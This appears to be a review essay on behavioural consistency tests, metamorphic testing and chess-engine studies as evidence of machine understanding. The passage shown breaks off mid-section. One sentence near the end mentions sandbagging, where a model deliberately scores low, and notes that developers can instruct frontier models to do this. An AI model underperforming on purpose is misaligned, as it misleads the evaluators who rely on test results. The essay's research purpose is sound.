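# What behavioural consistency tests can establish about machine understanding

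## Understanding and how a machine can be tested for it

A behavioural consistency test asks an AI model related questions and checks whether the answers fit together. Researchers use such tests to judge how well a model understands a subject, often when they don't have the right answers available. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give a small example of inconsistency in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The model explained it clearly and correctly, but when asked to write text in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. It then seemed to recognise that they did not.

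GPT-4o's explanation of an ABAB rhyme suggests that it understood the scheme, but its verse suggests that it did not. A pupil who could explain the scheme and hear that two words fail to rhyme would be unlikely to hand in that verse. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) note that people who can explain a thing can usually also predict it, diagnose it and reason about how it might have gone otherwise, so we treat skill at explaining as a fairly reliable sign of the other skills, and failure at any of them as evidence against broader understanding. They argue that these inferences no longer reliably hold for language models, whose outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the difficulty is not specific to it. If one good answer is no longer reliable evidence that a model will give others, testers have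 to reconsider what a set of answers shows.

### What a language model does with a question

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Developers train the model on very large amounts of text to predict the next token from those before it. They then train it further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer human raters prefer.

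The prompt is the text that the model receives as input. The user's question is often only part of it, because the product around the model may add standing instructions, the conversation so far and documents it has looked up. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token. A separate rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A rule that always picks the most likely token tends to give the same answer each time. Other rules draw at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers even though the model has not changed. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples people see.

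Suppose a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question in seven draws out of ten and no in the other three. If it is asked twice, its answers will match with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The tester would see agreement more often than not, even though the model wavers, and would learn very little from it. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, warn that a single output on a single test item is probably a poor estimate of what a model can do. They suggest drawing several answers to each item and rewording it. GPT-4o's broken verse is also a single draw, so the same caution applies to it.

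The tests discussed here are behavioural, meaning that they use only a system's inputs and outputs. School exams are behavioural tests, and so are benchmarks, the standard way to measure progress in AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a single correct response. These correct responses are usually called the ground truth, but the term is most useful if it covers correct answers whether or not the tester knows them. Anyone can look up a rhyme scheme, for example. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a harder case, in which a doctor consults a model about a patient whose illness perplexes her. The patient has some definite illness, so a ground truth exists, but the doctor consulted the model because she does not know it. She therefore cannot mark the diagnosis right or wrong, though she can still check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

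### Three accounts of understanding

Whether appropriate answers are a sign of understanding depends on what understanding is, and there is no agreement on that. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided over whether models understand what they read and write. The disagreement is partly about the models and partly about what "understanding" means. Three accounts of its meaning matter most for testing.

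In the oldest account of understanding, to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates this by contrasting understanding with knowledge. A person can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing about why, or about what rain is. Understanding involves grasping several things together. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as the grasp of "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". Stephen Grimm, another philosopher, compares what is grasped to a map of dependences, with a node for each thing that can vary and arrows for what affects what. He argues that grasping such a map requires the ability to anticipate how a change at one node will or will not affect the others.

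Kvanvig's connections hold among pieces of information, and he likens them to what other philosophers call coherence, whereas Grimm's hold in the world, for example between the faulty wiring and the fire. Someone with a thoroughly coherent but false story about the fire would satisfy the coherence part of Kvanvig's account but no part of Grimm's. Kvanvig would also deny that this person understands the fire, since he requires the information to be true. Still, coherence is at least a component of understanding on his account, while on Grimm's it is only a hint that the person may have the connections in the world right. Both would accept answers to related questions as evidence, so the doctor could check whether the model's diagnosis fits what it says about the disease's course, complications and treatment. Grimm would also ask what would follow if something were changed.

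Other philosophers emphasise what a person who understands something can do. Alison Hills calls this ability cognitive control. Her example is the belief that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. Someone could accept this belief on another person's word and have only a dim sense of how its two halves are related. To understand it, they must be able to work with the relation, for instance by drawing further conclusions from it. Henk de Regt and others stress the ability to handle new cases. For example, car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest.

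This account requires stronger evidence, because a correct statement counts for little if the subject may have picked it up somewhere. The subject must give explanations, make predictions and, above all, succeed on cases unlike those it has already met. To test understanding of rhyme, a tester would ask for a verse on an odd topic, or a repair to a verse that someone has spoiled. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme but failed to use it, which on this view counts seriously against it. The two accounts can also be combined. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding a domain as having a mental model of its relations that enables prediction.

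The remaining account looks only at behaviour, and holds that anything that behaves as if it understands has a claim to be credited with understanding. Its best-known precursor is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Turing forecast that within about fifty years machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that his claim for the game was modest. Success would give good grounds for crediting the machine with intelligence, but failure would prove nothing, since an intelligent thing might be unable or unwilling to pass for a person. The machine would also have to succeed over many trials, against an interrogator who knew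 that one of the two was a machine.

Later writers developed a related thought of Ludwig Wittgenstein's into the view that to understand the word "bottle" is to be able to use it properly in different settings. Michael Dummett went further, arguing that a speaker's grasp of a meaning must be able to show itself in use. Van Dijk and colleagues give a more recent and pragmatic version. When we see a man running towards a bus stop, we credit him with a wish to catch the bus and correctly expect him to wave at the driver. They hold that we ascribe understanding to one another for the same reason, because it lets us predict behaviour without knowing the machinery behind it, and that we may do so with language models where it serves us equally well. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) credits large models with "mastery in normal usage" and says it is hard to maintain that frontier models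 do not understand language at all.

Long, ordinary, successful use would count as evidence here. On this view, the rhyme case is a failed forecast, because anyone who credited GPT-4o with understanding the scheme would have expected a verse that rhymed. The standing objection to this approach is that quite different processes can produce the same behaviour, and some of them are plainly unintelligent. Lyre (2024) believes that language models understand language in an elementary sense, but *Understanding AI* sets purely behavioural methods aside for this reason, citing Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies.

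### Evidence of understanding, or understanding itself

The three accounts differ most clearly in an example from *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of past observations, with one distance for each time, and reads off the entry. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula leaves out air friction, so on a particular set of questions EQUATION gets 76 per cent right and LOOK-UP gets 83. Dr Benchmark holds that understanding consists at least partly of performance, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode regards performance as indirect evidence of something inside the system, and prefers EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time.

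They have the same facts, and scoring the same questions again will not resolve their disagreement. A new question might, such as one about a time that is not in the table, which EQUATION can answer and LOOK-UP cannot. Hills and de Regt would therefore agree with Dr Decode about which system understands more, without needing to look inside either. Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers behave much as if they agreed. These researchers credit a model with "reasoning" based on a few hundred problems, which makes sense only if the score is evidence of an ability that extends beyond those problems.

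Some critics would not accept any of this as enough. Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models and concluded that training on linguistic form alone cannot produce a grasp of meaning, however large the model. Their objection concerns a system's history and its contact with the world, so a person who accepts it can grant that every answer was right and consistent with the rest, and still deny that the model understood. No test made only of questions and answers will change that person's mind, and the disagreement can be settled, if at all, only by argument about meaning.

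### Consciousness is a separate question

Behavioural tests of understanding do not address whether a machine is conscious, and most of the philosophers above do not need to settle that question, though people often confuse it with whether the machine understands. De Regt separates understanding from the feeling of understanding and argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift but are badly wrong. Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, a podcast interview, describes de Regt's account as independent of subjective awareness and reports that he and his colleagues have begun work on a common benchmark for humans and machines. Lyre likewise separates understanding language from consciousness, citing experiments which suggest that people can process the meaning of words unconsciously.

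Pepperell (2022), in *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?*, disagrees, arguing that human understanding involves consciousness and that this may partly explain why people outdo machines at some tasks. But he accepts that machines can perform well at language and image tasks without consciousness, and is willing to call that capacity "artificial understanding". Readers who share his view can take "understanding" in that weaker sense when the report discusses tests of models.

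### Four claims a test might support

Suppose a tester asks a model several dozen related questions about rhyme, and all the answers are consistent with one another. The result could support any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. *These answers agree.* The tester has the answers on the page and can see that they do.
2. *The model's answers agree in general.* They would also have agreed on a second draw, with the questions reworded, and on related questions that the tester never asked.
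3. *The model is competent in the subject.* Competence is the capacity a system has under suitable conditions. Performance is how well its behaviour on a given occasion meets the standard of the task.
4. *The model understands the subject.*

Published results usually establish the first claim, but headlines tend to report the last. Generalising from these answers to others is ordinary statistical inference, and its reliability depends on the sample. If the test had repeated the question only once, for example, the model that said yes seven times in ten would have been more likely to pass than fail. Agreement alone does not establish competence, because answers can agree and all be wrong. Chen and colleagues note that performance may also hide a competence that would appear under other conditions, or exceed any real ability, as when developers have tuned a model to the benchmark that measures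 it.

Whether competence amounts to understanding depends on the account of understanding. For Hills or de Regt, competence may be enough if it includes explaining, predicting and coping with new cases. Dr Decode also requires evidence about what goes on inside the model. Chen and colleagues advise stating which system and which subject a claim is about, and narrowing either one until the evidence covers it. The exchange with Mancoridis and colleagues is enough to support the claim that GPT-4o can explain the ABAB scheme. The claim that GPT-4o understands verse would need much more evidence, and would have to be reconciled with the missing rhyme.

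## What a consistency check is

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalises the kind of check that the doctor could run on her model's answers. The checks are meant mainly for models that outperform people and whose individual decisions nobody can grade.

Let x₁, x₂, … be inputs to a model f. Each input has a correct answer, which the tester may not know. A consistency rule consists of two relations, P and Q, both simple enough for a person to verify. Whenever the inputs stand in relation P, their correct answers must stand in relation Q. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all such inputs, its own answers stand in relation Q too:

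P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Their example, written three years before the tournament, is the 2026 football World Cup. Let x₁ be the question of how likely Argentina is to win, and x₂ the question of how likely Argentina is to survive the group stage. Relation P holds because a team cannot win without surviving the group stage. Relation Q then requires the answer to x₁ to be no higher than the answer to x₂. A model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage.

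Suppose the model's answer for the group stage is 40 per cent. Correct answers always stand in relation Q, and these two don't, so at least one is wrong. The tester can't tell from this alone whether 50 is too high, 40 is too low, or both are wrong. To find out, the tester needs other evidence about Argentina.

We can call the inconsistent pair of forecasts wrong before anyone has played, because another pair has a lower Brier loss whatever happens. Brier loss is the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The inconsistent pair's total loss is 0.61 if Argentina wins, 0.61 if it gets through the group and then loses, and 0.41 if it goes out in the group. A forecaster who said 45 per cent to both questions would have losses of 0.605, 0.505 and 0.405 in the same three cases.

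All this depends on the rule being sound, meaning that P guarantees Q. Fluri and colleagues therefore kept mainly to rules without exceptions and accepted that they would miss some errors. Even so, they relied on paraphrases written by another model. They checked these by hand but concede that a few may describe slightly different events.

A single violation shows that a model is inconsistent, but no number of passes proves that it is consistent, because the rule covers every set of inputs that satisfies P. A model that answered 50 per cent to every question would pass the football check for every team in the tournament.

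### The origin in software testing

Programmers faced the same problem long before language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) deals with programs that have no practical test oracle, meaning no practical way to tell whether an output is correct. One example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester can swap the start and end points, run the program again and compare the two distances. If they differ, the program has a fault.

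They called the method metamorphic because it turns old test cases into new ones, and they were especially interested in old cases that the program had apparently got right. For example, suppose a program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. A search for 25 correctly returns position six, even though a bug makes the program skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. Searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, expose the bug because the program reports that neither is in the list.

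Such a test relies on a link between inputs and outputs that software testers call a *metamorphic relation*. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines it as a necessary property of the function under test. Every correct program has this property, but a faulty one may have it too. For example, a route-finder that returned zero for every pair of towns would pass the swap test.

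Fluri and colleagues present their checks as metamorphic testing applied where the ground truth is beyond human knowledge, not just hard to obtain. Failures are also usually much harder to diagnose in a neural network than in conventional software. Chen, Cheung and Yiu designed each new test with a likely programming error in mind, so a failure pointed towards a particular part of the code. Testers of a neural network have no comparable list of likely errors to work from.

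### The main kinds of check

The table gives one example of each common kind of check. Most come from the forecasting questions that Fluri and colleagues asked language models. The reversal example reuses the route-finder, and the last row comes from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026).

| Kind of check | Related questions | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
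| Paraphrase | Will the Cavendish banana's share of world exports fall below half by 2035? The same question in other words. | Equal probabilities |
| Negation | Will women hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035? Will they hold half or fewer? | Probabilities that sum to one |
| Reversal | What is the shortest distance from x to y? From y to x? | Equal distances |
| Monotonicity | What will the men's 100-metre record be in 2028? In 2032? | A later time no slower than the earlier one |
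| Probability rules | How likely is A? B? A if B happens? B if A happens? | Bayes' rule |
| Generator-evaluator | Rewrite this multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct. Now solve it. | The choice of "none of the above" |

Some of these checks are easier to pass without thought than others. A model that gave 80 per cent as its answer to every question would pass every paraphrase check and fail every negation check. Bayes' rule relates four answers. If a model gives A a 20 per cent chance, B a 40 per cent chance, and A a 30 per cent chance if B happens, then the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. To be consistent, the model must give B a chance of 0.12 ÷ 0.2, or 60 per cent, if A happens.

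Other rules of this type come from logic. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) includes transitivity checks. A model that accepts that a Golden Retriever is a dog, and that every dog is a mammal, must also accept that a Golden Retriever is a mammal.

In a generator-evaluator test, the model is asked to produce something that meets a stated criterion and then to judge whether the result meets it. GPT-4o's verdict on its own unrhymed verse is an example. The second question contains the model's first answer, so the tester cannot write it in advance. A violation means that either the result misses the criterion or the judgement is mistaken, and again the check alone doesn't show which.

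Fluri and colleagues ran four of these checks on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2. GPT-4 produced strong violations in 10.9 per cent of negation checks, 12.5 per cent of paraphrase checks and 16.0 per cent of monotonicity checks, compared with 52.6, 30.8 and 42.0 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. On Bayes' rule, GPT-4 did little better than GPT-3.5-turbo, with 58.8 per cent against 68.6. The Bayes' rule rates are high partly because the score was the square root of the discrepancy, so any gap above 0.04 between the two sides of the equation counted as strong.

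They also told GPT-4 to formulate the opposite question first and answer both together. Its strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and its performance on Bayes' rule did not improve. A good result on one kind of check is therefore weak evidence about the others, particularly if someone has tuned the model to pass that check.

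### Asking again and asking something else

A repeated-run check involves asking the model the same question several times and requiring the same answer each time. It fits the general form of a consistency check, but it detects random variation between runs rather than conflicts between answers to different questions. A model that always picked the most likely token would normally pass, even if it gave a probability of 80 per cent both to an event and to its opposite.

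Imel and Qi (2026) show in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* that the reverse can also happen. Suppose a model reports either 0.2 or 0.8 for a claim, with equal probability, and independently does the same for the claim's opposite. Both reports average 0.5, so the averages sum to one, as they should. But half of all pairs sum to 0.4 or 1.6, and the sums differ from one by 0.3 on average. Averaging many draws removes this inconsistency, but it cannot help a model whose average answers conflict.

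Real models show both problems, so researchers have to separate them. Fluri and colleagues repeated their paraphrase experiment with the same wording four times, and found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. Imel and Qi tested three small open models on pairs such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue", where one had to be true. The discrepancy persisted under repeated sampling, and was two to ten times as large as the change produced by rewording.

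The word "consistency" is also used more loosely in research on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking actions. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) uses it to mean how similarly an agent works from one attempt to another. Three agents built on Meta's Llama models scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on repeated attempts at the same task, but below 0.09 across different tasks. These scores do not count violations in the sense used here, because an agent can change its methods without contradicting itself.

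### Correcting for chance

Two answers can agree by luck, and luck helps more on some tests than on others. Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for this with a standard formula. If C is the observed rate of agreement and p the rate that guessing would produce, the corrected score is

(C − p) / (1 − p)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. If a model agrees with itself 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no test, where p is 1/2, its corrected score is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. If it must pick one particular option out of five, p is 1/5 and the same raw figure gives 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, which is much further above guessing. The model from the previous section that said yes seven times in ten agreed with itself 58 per cent of the time, which corrects to only 0.16.

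The formula corrects for random guessing but not for a tendency to favour one answer. A model that said yes nine times in ten, whatever the question, would match itself in 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 per cent of pairs and get a corrected score of 0.64. Setting p to the agreement expected from the model's own rate of saying yes, which is also 0.82, lowers the score to 0. The problem is worse in generator-evaluator tests where the expected verdict is always yes, because a model that approved everything would score a perfect 1. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating such a tendency from real consistency needs more work. One remedy is to include questions to which the consistent answer is no.

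### The chess study of 2023

Fluri and colleagues wanted to test a system that was already better than any human, and in 2023 that meant a game-player. They chose Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. For each position, Leela searches through possible continuations and returns a number from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). Nobody can say what the right number is for a typical position, but the rules of chess imply that certain pairs of positions must have matching values. They used four such rules:

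- If a player has only one legal move, making it changes nothing, so the evaluation should be the same before and after.
- Without pawns or castling, direction on the board has no significance, so rotating or reflecting the board should leave the evaluation alone.
- If White and Black exchange their entire set-ups, the player to move should have the same prospects as before.
- Playing the move that the engine itself recommends should barely change the evaluation, which already assumes the best play by both sides.

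For the rotation and reflection rule, they generated 200,000 artificial positions with eight pieces each. For each of the other rules, they took 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The table gives the share of positions in which Leela's two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
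| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Exchange of sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Small discrepancies were common and large ones very rare. Leela's discrepancy exceeded 0.5, half the distance between a draw and a win, in about 180 of the 200,000 rotated or reflected positions. The rows do not rank the rules fairly, because the researchers applied seven transformations to each artificial position and kept the largest discrepancy.

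Some of the rare failures were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, Leela's estimate of Black's chances fell to zero, because the move allowed White to mate. We can tell which of the two estimates was wrong here, but only because of the mate.

More search reduced the inconsistencies, though slowly. The researchers repeated the recommended-move test with different numbers of nodes, roughly the positions Leela examines before answering. With a single node, 53.9 per cent of evaluations differed by more than 0.05. This fell to 19.5 per cent with 400 nodes, the setting used for the table, and to 6.5 per cent with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes therefore cut these violations to a third, and it cut the number of larger discrepancies by a factor of up to 6.6.

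They then used a genetic algorithm to search for large discrepancies. It started from random boards, kept those whose evaluations changed most after a half-turn of the board, exchanged pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process. Over 50,000 positions, with Leela at 1,600 nodes, it found discrepancies above 0.75 in 0.09 per cent of cases, nine times the 0.01 per cent that random sampling found. It found fewer discrepancies above 0.05 than random sampling did, 8.9 per cent against 15.0. A low failure rate on randomly chosen positions is therefore a poor guide to how many severe failures a targeted search would find.

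Stockfish, a rival engine, also broke all four rules. The researchers had set it to search just enough to match Leela's results over at least a thousand games. When the sides were exchanged, Stockfish's evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 25.0 per cent of positions, compared with 0.4 per cent for Leela. The two engines' scores are not strictly comparable, and Stockfish's tend towards the extremes, but the engines do not seem to have been equally consistent, even though they were equally strong.

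### What it means that a superhuman player fails

A chess engine counts as superhuman because of the games it wins. It can misjudge one position in several thousand and still beat every human opponent, because they misjudge many more. Leela's violations are therefore compatible with extraordinary skill at chess. A single violation doesn't prove incompetence, since even the strongest players in the world commit them.

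A beginner can see that turning around a chessboard without pawns doesn't change the problem, but Leela's evaluation sometimes changed with the board's orientation. On Stephen Grimm's account of understanding as a grasp of what depends on what, that is a real gap. The gap would count less against Leela on Henk de Regt's account, which emphasises success with new cases, because the engine handles unfamiliar positions better than any person.

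Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated earlier checks on Stockfish that had limited the engine to looking ten half-moves ahead, and reproduced the violations. When the engine looked twice as far ahead, violations remained in the original mixture of positions, many of them randomly generated, but most disappeared in positions from real games. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, every one had a search depth beyond which the violations stopped.

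Martin and colleagues traced the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish searches legal moves. Reflecting the board changes this arbitrary order, which affects the lines the engine explores in a short search. Forcing the engine to use matching orders removed over 95 per cent of the discrepancies in random positions at a depth of ten, but only about a tenth at a depth of twenty. The researchers call the behaviour a feature and not a bug, because a fix would slow the engine down without making it play better.

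The logic of the check still holds, because two different values for the same position cannot both be right. But a shallow evaluation is a provisional estimate that the engine revises as it searches. The violation proves that an output was wrong, and showing that the error reveals a defect in the player takes further argument. Their study concerned Stockfish, not Leela, although Leela's violations also became rarer with more search.

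### Checks on later systems

More recently, Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, applied similar checks to general-purpose language models. They wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. One reformulation replaced "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the originals correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3 per cent of the questions. If it had been equally accurate on every version and its errors had been independent, it would have got all five right about 95 per cent of the time. Changing a sentence to the passive voice did almost no harm, while using the contrapositive did the most.

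Letting the model reason at length before answering raised its score to 85.4 per cent, and o4-mini, an older model built for reasoning, reached 96.9. But the larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6 per cent, because with more reasoning it began to answer "cannot be determined" to questions about "all" and "some" that had definite answers. Gu and Chen marked every answer against a key, so their test works only where the correct answers are known. A model that got all five versions wrong in the same way would fail their test, but would pass a check that only compared the answers with one another.

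In *Beyond Accuracy*, a second chess study, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six language models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of positions in standard chess notation. They counted a pair as consistent if the model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a bishop or knight. When they rotated pawnless boards by 180 degrees, no model was consistent on more than 10.6 per cent of 500 pairs. They also swapped the colours, mirrored the board left to right, and replaced the notation with a description in words. For these three changes taken together, between 13.0 and 40.9 per cent of the pairs that a model scored normally were inconsistent.

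Five of the six models answered without a reasoning step, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated positions, usually on the ground that they were illegal. In 818 of those cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models often misread the rotated notation, so many of the failures began before any judgement about chess.

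## What a failed check shows

Leela's conflicting evaluations and GPT-4o's unrhymed verse both tempt people to conclude that the system does not understand its subject. Written out in full, the reasoning has five steps:

1. The system's answers violate a relation that the correct answers must satisfy.
2. So at least one of the answers is wrong.
3. A system that understood the subject would not err in this way.
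4. No auxiliary factor caused the error. An auxiliary factor is a cause of failure that is not part of the competence being tested, such as an awkward answer format.
5. So the system does not understand the subject.

Only the step to 2 is deductive. If the rule behind the check is sound, a violation guarantees an error, whatever kind of system produced it. People who understand a subject still make mistakes in it, so step 3 is believable only if it means that a system that understands the subject would seldom err in this way. From that we can infer only that a lack of understanding is likely. Step 4 is a claim about the cause of the error, and the tester has seen only the error.

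Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, gave seven small language models sentences from biomedical abstracts and asked whether each one stated a direct cause, a hedged cause, a correlation or no relationship. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Six of the models scored between 17.5 and 25.1 per cent, and the best scored 32.8. The training text of those six included half of the sentences, yet they did no better on that half. The researchers therefore attribute the failures to a lack of structured causal representation rather than too little exposure to examples. Their experiment is evidence against the exposure explanation, but it doesn't rule out others. For example, the models may have struggled with the multiple-choice format, since four of the seven had never been trained to follow instructions.

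### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate the distinction with two students. One passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the material, while the other knows the material but fails because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers allow for the first case but forget the second, explaining away a model's successes but taking its failures at face value. They call this habit "auxiliary oversight" and suspect that it is an overreaction to the opposite mistake of treating models as if they were people.

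Anyone can excuse a failure by blaming nerves or their equivalent, but the idea of competence is empty if no failure can count against it. A tester can check such an excuse by changing only the factor it blames. If an awkward format caused the errors, for example, they should disappear when the format changes. If they persist, the format was not the cause. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models, and some are much easier to remove than others.

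### Task demands

A task demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. Suppose we want to know whether a model can tell good grammar from bad. We could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better, or we could feed in each sentence separately and compare the probabilities the model assigns them. Asking requires the model to interpret a question about language and reply with a number, but comparing probabilities requires neither.

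Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tried both methods on 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Comparing probabilities generally gave better results. The advantage tended to shrink as models grew, although it hardly changed with size in two of the five model families. Hu and Frank found a similar trend when models had to predict a word or complete a pattern of digits, but no clear trend for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. They also tested one model at ten stages of its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

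Hu and Frank's results weaken the argument about causal understanding. Three of the seven models in the experiment behind that argument belonged to the Pythia family, and Pythia models barely beat chance when Hu and Frank asked them which of two sentences was grammatical. Models that do so badly with questions about language might fail almost any test in that form, so their guesses about causes are poor evidence that they lack causal understanding.

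Task demands are different from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder but still test the same skill, while putting the sums in a story adds a demand, because a child may now fail through poor reading. Unequal demands can also make comparisons between models and people unfair. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

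### Limits on computation

A student who cannot solve a problem in her head may solve it with pen and paper. Similarly, a language model that must answer immediately can do only a limited amount of computation first. If it writes out intermediate steps, each new token gives it another round of computation and a record of the work so far.

Even very easy questions can show the effect. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a letter-counting test in which six models answered 80.3 per cent of 3,000 questions correctly without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with a high reasoning setting. Two of the models, both versions of Claude, made no mistakes under either setting. Letter counting is awkward for models because they receive text as tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", and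 compares the resulting errors to a limit of perception rather than thought. The near-perfect score with reasoning suggests that most of these models could count letters all along if allowed to reason.

More computation does not always make a model's answers consistent. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described queues of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. They also wrote a second version of each queue, which turned some of the statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffled them. For queues of four to 1,024 people, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to the two versions 79.2 per cent of the time without reasoning, and 99.4 per cent of the time at high effort. With 2,048 people, its answers at high effort matched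 only 67.0 per cent of the time. It answered 94.0 per cent of the original versions correctly, but only 65.0 per cent of the rewritten ones. Jiang and Zhai also changed the presentation of these longest queues, so length may not be the whole cause.

### Interference between mechanisms

A model may also have a sound method for a task and a worse one that interferes with it. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In one experiment, a small network had developed a general method for such sums but still did badly on new ones because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its performance recovered only after further training had removed the memorised answers.

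That network's answers looked much like those of a network that had never found the method. A tester can reword a question or allow more reasoning, but cannot switch off a memorised table without changing the model's internals. Behavioural tests alone can therefore show that an auxiliary factor probably didn't cause a failure, but cannot rule it out. A model may also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) notes that developers can instruct frontier models to do this selectively.

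### The dispute over letter strings

The best-known argument about auxiliary factors in language models is about a type of puzzle that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at most puzzles of this kind, and credited the model with an ability to reason by analogy. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reciting memorised answers. They argued that a general ability should not depend on the alphabet, so they rewrote the puzzles in a made-up one beginning x y l k w b, which they printed above each question.

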